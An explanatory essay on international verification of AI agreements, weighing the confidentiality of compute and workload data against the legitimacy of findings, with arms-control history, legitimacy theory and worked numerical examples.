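# Secrecy versus legitimacy in international AI verification data

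## What AI verification data is and who might see it

International verification of AI means checking whether the parties to an agreement on advanced AI are keeping it. No agreement with such checks exists yet, but researchers have described in some detail what they might involve. Many of the proposed checks focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, and training a leading model takes thousands of those chips for months, so inspectors would have something physical to count, measure and visit.

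The basic reason for verification, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that a government may refuse to restrain its own AI developers if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Verification would ease that fear. It would also produce many records about a technology that firms and armed forces guard closely, and somebody would have to decide who may read them.

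People disagree about who should see the data. Some think firms and powerful states will join only if it stays confidential. Others think people will distrust and dispute any finding that outsiders cannot check. A compromise would give the data to every government in the agreement but not to the public, roughly as the nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna (the CTBTO) does with its sensor data.

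### From sensor to verdict

Suppose forty countries agree that developers must declare any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations before starting it, and set up a body to check compliance. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and an operation is a single step of arithmetic.

One member country has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. The operator has declared that the chips' workload (the job they are doing) is only answering users' requests to an existing model. The body's meter on the site's power supply records a nearly flat 28 megawatts, day and night, for 60 days. The meter readings, the chip count and the operator's declaration are all monitoring data, which are records and measurements that nobody has interpreted yet.

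An analyst at the body now interprets them. Users sleep, so a site that answers their requests ought to draw less power at night, and a flat load looks more like training. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the ceiling for the whole site is

20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

Chips never run at their theoretical maximum, so the analyst assumes 40% of it and gets about 4.1 × 10²⁵, four times the threshold. The analyst then writes that the site probably carried out an undeclared training run. A technical statement like this, drawn from the data, is called a finding.

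The operator objects that only one fifth of the chips were used for training, while the rest were processing document archives for business customers, which keeps chips busy around the clock. One fifth of the site would perform 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, which is under the limit, and 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 50%, which is just over it. The finding therefore depends on whether the operator is telling the truth about the split, which would take detailed workload records to settle, and on the utilisation figure used in the body's method. Analysts could not look that figure up. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation, and the power draw that goes with it, among the open research problems.

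The next step is the compliance judgement, the political or legal decision about whether a party has broken the agreement. In the invented case, a council of member governments makes this decision. The council could call the episode a violation, attribute it to sloppy paperwork, or find the evidence too uncertain to act on. Alliances and trade will influence the vote, as will the calculations.

Baker and colleagues note that if the operator refuses to hand over the detailed records, members could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Either approach is awkward for an honest firm, because an operator that withholds its logs to protect trade secrets looks the same from outside as one that is hiding a training run.

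Baker and colleagues distinguish compliance with a technical rule from achieving the policy aim behind it. Even if inspectors correctly verify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, they may still not know whether that limit deals with the danger.

### The kinds of data

A real agreement would draw on more than a power meter. The main kinds of monitoring data are these:

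- Chip inventories record how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them.
- Site locations are the addresses of data centres, including any that a government would rather not advertise.
- Power use is the electricity a site or a group of chips draws over time.
- Workload records are logs of what the chips computed, in anything from a one-line summary to the full code.
- Training declarations are developers' own statements about the models they have trained or plan to train.
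- Inspection notes are what inspectors write down on site, including what staff tell them.
- Test results are a model's scores on evaluations, for example of how far it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

Some types of AI verification data would reveal much more than others. For example, a rival would learn much less from an electricity reading than from training code.

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared uses, at known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

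According to Baker and colleagues, the technical sources need substantial research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat, while the human sources need relatively little preparation. If that is still roughly right, an agreement signed soon would rely heavily on human sources, whose evidence is some of the hardest to publish. A whistleblower's account can identify the whistleblower, and Baker and colleagues have in mind whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and non-public. They also rate intelligence work as harder for third parties to verify.

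### What is secret, and from whom

People who call a verification system "secret" or "open" often don't say what is secret or from whom. At least four things could be secret: the raw data, such as the meter readings; the method, including the 40% assumption; the finding itself; and the deliberation, meaning the arguments among governments before they reach a judgement.

At least five audiences might want to see each kind of data: the verification body's own staff, rival governments, other governments in the agreement, outside scientists, and the public. Rival governments are listed separately because they have the most to gain from stolen designs and are also the most likely to make accusations. The table shows one arrangement that the forty countries might choose.

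| | Body's staff | Rival governments | Other member governments | Outside scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Method | Yes | Yes | Yes | A vetted panel | No |
| Finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | A vetted panel | Short summary |
| Deliberation | Some | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Different groups could reasonably disagree about how open this arrangement is. A chip company might find it restrictive enough, a journalist would call it closed, and a foreign ministry would probably call it fairly open, since the ministry sees everything except the raw data.

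Publishing only part of this material limits what outsiders can check. If the body published the meter readings but not its method, the system would look open, but outsiders could not tell whether the analyst had assumed 40% or 50%, which in the disputed case is the difference between compliance and violation. If it published the method but not the readings, outsiders could examine the reasoning but would have to take the inputs on trust. One reason to keep the method secret is that an operator who knows analysts look for a flat load can turn some chips down at night to avoid showing one.

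Governments bargain more freely when the council's deliberations are secret, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the council followed its technical staff or overruled them.

Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to mean protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access and above all from theft. This mostly concerns the top row of the table. A body could fully protect that information and still publish every finding, so some of the disagreement about secrecy and openness may come from people arguing about different cells.

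### Two senses of legitimacy

The case for openness usually rests on legitimacy, a body's standing to have its findings accepted. Legitimacy can mean a right to be heeded, which a body may have because governments consented to its powers, it followed its own rules and it gave the accused a fair chance to answer. It can also mean that people believe the body has that right, whether or not it does. Political theorists tend to call the right normative legitimacy and the belief descriptive or sociological legitimacy.

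In the invented case, the council could follow the agreement exactly and most people in the accused country could still believe a rival had fabricated the finding. Conversely, a private research group with no mandate might persuade most of the world if it had satellite photographs and a good track record.

Secrecy affects a verification body's right to be heeded differently from the belief that it has that right. If forty governments agreed beforehand that raw data would stay with the staff, it is hard to see how withholding the data from them would take away the body's right to be heeded, at least by those forty. It is harder to say whether the body owes more to the public, who signed nothing. Withholding evidence from an accused country is different, because the country cannot answer evidence it has never seen.

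Each audience has to be convinced separately. A finding that satisfies thirty-nine foreign ministries may not convince voters in a fortieth country. Publishing everything would not guarantee that people believe the finding either, because few people can read a power trace and the rest would have to trust whichever scientists had read it for them.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

No international body monitors AI. Talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to a first step, but they began only a few months ago and have so far avoided verification.

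On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and presented the idea as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their existing trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

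President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The governments reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

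An incident channel falls far short of verification because the country that had the incident decides whether to send an alert and how much to put in it, and the country that receives the alert gets no monitoring data to compare it with. If no alert comes, the receiving country cannot tell from the channel whether there was no incident or one was concealed. Even the basic arrangements were unclear two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

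The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried a speech of 10 November in which Bessent expected the two sides to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. In the terms used above, the governments would be sharing methods with each other. Sharing the test results would be a much bigger step, and Bessent did not mention it.

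Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent said the two sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

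None of these accounts mentions verification, and neither government seems to have published the results of a separate November session of the dialogue. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. The pledge would be unusually hard to check, because a data centre's power and workload records would show little about whether an officer approved a strike. The evidence would be in military command systems, which governments are even less willing to show to outsiders.

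Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, while the chip dispute continues. AsiaOne also reported that three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. An AI inspectorate would want to collect records of who holds chips and who rents them. Those records would also help Washington enforce its export limits, so Beijing has a practical reason to ask who else would read them.

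## The case for confidentiality: without it, firms and powerful states stay out

Supporters of confidentiality argue that if verification records were open, the countries an AI agreement most needs to cover would never join. Nobody can force a powerful country to take part. A government that expects its records to reach a rival can refuse to sign, and a firm that expects them to reach a competitor can lobby its government to refuse. The countries with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from a leak, and an agreement without them would restrain very little.

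### A deal that both sides can live with

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman make the most developed version of the argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They ask why countries keep paying for arms races when a deal could give them the same balance of power for less money. They find the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete. A country can always prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors look wherever they like, so something must make that option unattractive.

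In their model, country B could build a new weapon and country A wants to prevent it. In each round, A either makes B an offer on whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on trying to build the weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice.

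Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and arms, and A either puts up with this or responds at great cost. Both would do better if B refrained and A rewarded it. B will keep such a bargain if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the temptation. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that A notices a failed attempt. S is the value the two sides save by keeping the deal, G is B's gain from a successful attempt, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the total chance that A learns of the cheating.

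With the invented values λ = 10%, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the temptation on the right is 9 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so B stays honest only if τ is at least about 39%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

If A's spies and satellites can already reach 39%, the two countries can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors or report what it has. That raises τ, but it may also show A where B is vulnerable. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, so B won't open up that far. This maximum is the security requirement. If it is 60% in the invented case, any level of monitoring between 39% and 60% will work. If it is 30%, no level works, and both countries lose a deal they would have preferred.

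In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value. However tempting it was to cheat, the inspected state could keep allowing more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The obstacle is the militarily useful information that inspectors see while checking for cheating, which confidentiality is meant to protect.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

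After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, trace most of the obstruction to a few sensitive places. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was then backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model,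 no level of monitoring could satisfy both sides, and they argue that this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without any inspections, since a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They never agreed on limits for air and land forces. A factory making commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain resisted inspectors. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if inspections revealed the shortages, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

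Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a missile freeze that would have required inspections, but they did not reach an agreement. The later SALT I agreement did not need inspections because satellites could by then count missile silos. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the negotiators changed the limits from missiles to launchers because satellites could see launchers.

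The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were so small and mobile that satellites weren't enough to verify compliance. The United States first demanded inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. Officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one production facility on each side. At the Soviet plant, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so American engineers devised a scanner for the exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else. The United States accepted that the scanner could miss some violations.

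The INF case is probably the best evidence for the theory, because arguments over inspection kept delaying the treaty after the two sides had settled what to limit. It is not a clean test, because the inspection method was not the only thing that changed between the failed talks and the successful ones. The Soviet Union also had new leaders and had become willing to give up these missiles altogether. The 1964 comparison is weaker, since a freeze then would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, giving it another reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, which measures how important the cases are but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

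### What else inspectors would see in a data centre

How far these cases apply to AI depends on what else the inspected building contains. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows two ideas from Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in military and civilian life. A missile silo is easy to recognise and is separate from most other activity. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

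Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, they also see more that the treaty doesn't cover. Anti-satellite weapons had both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and inspections close enough to tell the difference would have exposed other military and commercial systems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons and failed each time.

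Daley places AI computing somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. A large training cluster is fairly easy to find, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one of these uses could learn about the others.

Firms worry about theft above all. A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues list weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the industry's highly sensitive information, and count any unauthorised access as a leak, even if the material never becomes public. Even limited data could help a competitor. Daley points out that a series of summary compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially to someone who combined them with satellite images and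 hiring records.

Verification can also expose customers' data. In the earlier example of the flat power load, the operator said most of its chips were processing archives for business customers. To prove this, it might have to open records belonging to companies that never agreed to an inspection.

American pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters. Negotiations on the protocol failed, but Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered.

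Governments also worry that verification data could help an enemy attack their data centres, since a treaty register listing every large site and its chips would make a convenient target list. In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the Iranian attacks. In October Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, after Russian strikes on Ukraine's own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes such attacks as a new front in war. A secret US paper from 1963, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, judged that the Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly because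 they might yield information for targeting.

Data centres' addresses are often not secret, however. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that when Iran's security chief threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed, disgruntled Americans responded by suggesting targets in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) makes a similar point about military bases, noting that inspectors can't give away locations that commercial satellites have already photographed.

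Location alone therefore seems a weak reason for secrecy. A rival would learn more from knowing which sites do national-security work, how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley thinks a monitor could discover all of this. A saboteur would want to know the same things. A government that has fallen behind might also want to hide how little it has, as Britain did in 1932.

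### How many people can read the data

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a party gains 10 by joining an agreement and loses 200 if its data leaks. If p is the chance of a leak, the party's expected benefit is 10 − 200p, so it joins only if p is below 5%. If each reader independently leaks with probability 0.1%, then for n readers

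p = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each reader is 99.9% reliable, the chance of a leak with 50 readers is about 4.9%, and joining is just worthwhile. With 100 readers the chance is about 9.5%, and the party expects to lose about 9 by joining. The party can accept at most 51 readers. If forty governments had two readers each, the 80 readers would raise the chance to 7.7%, and the party would stay out.

The limit on readers depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling the gain from joining to 20 raises it from 51 to 105. Cutting the harm from 200 to 20 instead, perhaps by replacing detailed logs with summaries, raises it to 692. Publishing data is equivalent to a certain leak, so this party could accept publishing anything whose exposure would harm it by less than 10. The argument for restricting readers is therefore much stronger for model weights than for a yearly total of electricity use.

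Real leaks wouldn't follow this formula closely. A single break-in at a shared server could expose everything, however few people had permission to read it. The 0.1% figure is also wrong for some readers, such as an official of a rival government, whose job may include passing useful information home.

### Tests that people can prepare for

Some supporters of secrecy worry more about cheating than about spying. During the Cold War, American verification relied partly on the Soviet Union not knowing when satellites were overhead or what they could see. Vaynman writes that in 1979 the United States feared the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American satellites, and congressional leaders questioned whether the satellites could still verify the SALT II agreement.

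AI offers similar opportunities to cheat, both to operators who turn chips down at night to disguise a training run and to developers whose models are being tested. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise a test of its public product from the prompts or the internet addresses they came from, and fake the results, though they add that tests may be hard to recognise. If the test measures whether a model can help build a weapon, a developer who had the questions in advance could train the model to answer them badly. Daley suggests that a trusted panel study the more sensitive ways of evading the rules and release its conclusions and their uncertainty while protecting its methods.

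Developers can game thresholds too. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, a developer can stop just short of it or split the work among several firms. Keeping the limit secret would not help much, because developers can't obey a limit they don't know. The body could still keep secret how close to the limit a site must come before analysts examine it more closely.

This argument conflicts with the one about espionage. A country that lets an instrument into its data centres will want to know what it records, and Vaynman argues that the country will otherwise suspect the worst. Her solution, which she calls "demonstrable control", is to limit what a device can collect in ways the monitored country can confirm for itself. American experts had to explain the missile scanner to their Soviet counterparts in technical detail. If a verification body hid its methods from the countries it inspects, cheating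 would be harder, but joining would be less attractive. For devices near the chips, openness with the inspected party is probably the better choice, since few operators would accept a sealed device without knowing its purpose. The body could still keep test questions secret until the day of the test.

### How far the argument reaches

In Coe and Vaynman's model, publishing data endangers a state only because its adversary can see it too. The model therefore supports withholding information that a rival could use, but gives no reason to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. It also implies that sharing data only among members doesn't protect a state whose adversary is a member. For firms' customers, by contrast, the publication of their personal data would itself be the harm.

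Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would get full access and tell the other side only whether the country was complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the monitor. A country might fear that the monitor was biased or that a rival had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq, and a confidentiality rule would not have reassured Saddam Hussein about that. Daley wants inspected parties to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed, but considers it unproven that this could work for AI computing against a hostile state.

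The argument for confidentiality can't justify hiding even a third-party monitor's findings from the other parties to the agreement, because a state can't punish cheating it never hears about. The main reason to hide findings from the public is to protect sources. Vaynman cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to reveal violations when doing so would expose their intelligence capabilities. She adds that commercial satellite images could sometimes support an accusation without exposing anything secret.

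Too much confidentiality can also defeat its own purpose. Daley describes a loop that starts when a country restricts its data for fear of spying. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and those checks revive the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the country meets the security requirement but not the transparency one.

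It is also unclear how seriously to take threats to stay out. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad. Soviet objections were only partly about security. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that inspections would expose how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition was basically an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was himself proposing highly intrusive checks, and at one point the Soviet position went further than the United States would accept.

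Firms have less freedom to stay out than governments do. Under the kind of agreement Daley describes, national law would bind laboratories and cloud providers once their government joined. Their main leverage is to lobby their government not to join, and a firm that simply dislikes limits on its business has good reason to cite trade secrets instead of saying so.

Negotiators can test whether an objection is sincere by offering the protection the objector says it needs. When the INF negotiators found a way to check missiles without exposing the rest of the factory, the Soviet Union signed. A party using secrecy as an excuse would presumably have found another objection. With Iraq, the United States kept demanding more access, took each refusal as a sign of guilt, and discovered only after invading that there were no weapons.

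## The case for openness: findings that cannot be checked will not be believed

The case of Iraq can also support the argument for openness, because the American government based its accusations against Iraq largely on intelligence that most other governments could not examine.

Supporters of open verification data can accept that secrecy helps persuade states to sign an agreement. They worry about what happens later, when the verification body accuses someone of a violation. Member governments then have to vote for penalties, and their firms have to keep obeying limits that a rival has apparently ignored. If nobody outside the body can check the accusation, supporters of openness expect governments and firms to judge it by what they already thought of the accuser and the accused.

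### Why informing insiders is not enough

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that governments' consent alone doesn't make an international body legitimate in the normative sense, meaning that it has the right to make rules. By their argument, an advance agreement among forty governments that raw data will stay with the staff wouldn't be enough to make that arrangement legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and Buchanan and Keohane think such governments have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy can hardly stay out of a body such as the World Trade Organization, and voters have little control over what international officials do. Global democracy isn't available as an alternative, since no worldwide political community exists to run it.

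Their alternative combines several tests. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and it must act in line with its own rules and goals. Their example of failing the last test is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damaging charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed its own accountability procedures.

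Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution passes these tests, because insiders know far more about its work. Buchanan and Keohane say that more people should be informed than those who can punish the institution, such as its largest member governments. They give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been very accountable to its biggest donors and so has had to follow their interests. Anyone who wants to argue that the Bank answers to the wrong governments needs information too. An AI body could have the same problem. If only the five governments with the most chips saw all the records, and they were content, a country with no AI laboratories would struggle to show that the 10²⁵ threshold left it unprotected.

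Buchanan and Keohane don't think publishing documents is enough either. Someone must be able to get the information at a reasonable cost, put it together and interpret it, and must care enough to use it. They rely on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and independent experts whose interests differ from the institution's for this. Buchanan and Keohane also expect this to give officials a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be looking, because officials can't predict which pieces of information outsiders will later put together.

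Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. A sensible buyer assumes the car is bad. Outsiders may be unable to find out whether an institution is breaking its rules, but they can easily notice that it refuses to answer questions. If it keeps refusing, Buchanan and Keohane would presume that it is illegitimate.

The comparison only partly fits a verification body. A car seller has few honest reasons to turn the mechanic away, but a verification body holds other people's records, which a rival could exploit. An honest body might therefore give the same reason for refusing access as a dishonest one. Buchanan and Keohane also write mostly about information on how an institution works, so their argument applies most directly to the body's methods, its reasons for each finding and its record of mistakes. It extends to raw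 data only where outsiders need the data to judge the body's work, as is probably true of the disputed data centre.

Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions. Citing the political scientist David Stasavage, they note that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes talks more likely to fail. They still want a "very strong but rebuttable presumption" of transparency, because public debate can correct the harm from too much openness, but the public has no democratic remedy for secret decisions by unaccountable officials. That reasoning suits a trade body better than an AI inspectorate, because public debate cannot recover stolen model weights.

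### Who needs to see the data, and why

Even an honest body makes mistakes, and outside experts may catch them. In the data-centre case, an engineer who has run similar sites might know whether 40% or 50% utilisation is realistic, and the body may not employ anyone with that experience.

How easily outsiders can check a claim depends on the claim. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green contrasts two kinds of code-breaking result. If an attack runs in a few hours, as one did against a weakened version of a scheme called HAWK, the researchers can share the program and anyone can watch it recover the keys. A modest speed-up in attacking AES, a standard cipher, is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the right claim. A finding about a training run looks more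 like the AES result, because nobody can rerun those 60 days and someone has to judge whether the analyst's assumptions were sensible.

A few good reviewers may be enough. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting an error, independently of the others. Ten reviewers would then spot it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, ten of them add only about 1 percentage point to the risk of a leak. A small vetted panel would then provide most of the benefit, and the need to catch errors would give little reason to publish to the whole world. This calculation overstates the panel's chances, though, because experts with the same training tend to miss the same things. Officials also can't easily know beforehand who will notice a mistake. In 1997, for example, seismologists outside government disputed American officials' suspicion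 that a tremor under the Kara Sea was a Russian nuclear test.

Governments without large intelligence services have a different reason to want the data. Most of the forty members would have little chance of detecting a rival's cheating on their own. If the body kept its data to itself, they would have to rely on its staff or a powerful ally when voting on accusations. Sharing the data with all member governments would address this concern without publication, provided the smaller governments had people who could read a power trace. Some would probably need help from universities, which would again increase the number of people who see the data.

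Finally, openness makes it harder for an accused country to deny a finding. If the evidence is secret, the country can call it invented without explaining any particular reading, and nobody outside the body can contradict it. Publication forces the country to account for specific facts, and experts can check its explanation. They could test the data-centre operator's account of how its chips were split, for example. Publication won't stop a determined government from denying a finding, as Russia showed when it rejected the inspectors' report on the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, but it lets everyone else weigh the evidence against the denial.

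The records at issue often belong to the accused, so a verification body could keep them closed by default and offer to release them if their owner disputes the finding. An owner who refused would find it harder to claim that the records had been faked, although it might still have real trade secrets to protect. The offer wouldn't work where the evidence came from a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service.

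### How much suspicion costs

An invented example shows how quickly distrust can weaken a finding. A reader considers 1,000 cases and thinks the chance of a violation in each is 10%, so 100 are violations and 900 are innocent. The verification body detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms in 2% of innocent cases, so it accuses 90 violators and 18 innocent parties. Since 90 of its 108 accusations are right, a finding should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to 83%.

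Another reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the body would allege a violation whatever the data showed, perhaps because a powerful member controls it. Of 100 violators, this reader expects the body to accuse 20 regardless of the data and 90% of the other 80, or 92 in total. Of 900 innocent parties, the reader expects it to accuse 180 regardless of the data and 2% of the other 720, or about 194 in total. Since 92 of the 286 accusations would be right, the reader would give an accusation a 32% chance of being true. If open data cut the reader's suspicion of the body from 20% to 2%, that chance would rise to 72%.

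In general, let p be the belief before the finding, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the suspicion that the body would make the accusation regardless. Then

belief after the finding = p[s + (1 − s)d] ÷ {p[s + (1 − s)d] + (1 − p)[s + (1 − s)f]}

The table adds a reader who began by thinking the accused almost certainly innocent.

| Suspicion that the body would accuse regardless | Belief after a finding, starting at 10% | Belief after a finding, starting at 1% |
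|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 31% |
| 2% | 72% | 19% |
| 20% | 32% | 4% |

Better sensors do little to persuade a suspicious reader. Someone who put the chance of guilt at 10% before the finding, and whose suspicion is above about 8%, will still think the accused is more likely innocent. For a reader with 20% suspicion, even perfect sensors, which catch every violation and never raise a false alarm, would raise the estimated chance of guilt only from 32% to 36%. A body facing this much suspicion would gain more by reducing distrust than by buying better sensors.

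Openness has limits here too. A reader who initially sees only a 1% chance of a violation remains unconvinced even when the data are open, and many citizens of an accused country might start there. Suspicion of the body also weakens clean reports less, in absolute terms, than findings of a violation. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the body would clear a country whatever the evidence, a clean report still lowers their belief in a violation from 10% to about 3%, compared with 1% for a trusting reader.

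The example also assumes its most important step, that open data would cut suspicion from 20% to 2%. Nobody has measured this effect for a verification body.

### What survey experiments suggest

Political scientists have tested some related questions with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information about an organisation and then compare the groups' confidence in it.

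One such experiment, in *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, covered the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN Security Council and the UN climate body. None of the treatments, which concerned the organisations' procedures and performance, changed people's confidence in the climate body. The researchers suggest that people may trust it simply because it deals with climate change, and so care less about how it works. They found that institutional qualities mattered more for the other two, and suggest that the IMF's contested aims may make people more attentive to how it works and what it achieves.

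If people saw an AI verification body mainly as protection against a danger, openness might add little to their confidence in it. If they saw it as a tool that one great power used against another's industry, its procedures would probably matter more.

Who speaks about an international organisation also affects how people view it. In *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020) ran an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries to test how statements by elites change people's views of five such organisations. The related book *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) covers Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and reports that statements by member governments and NGOs had stronger effects than statements by the organisations themselves.

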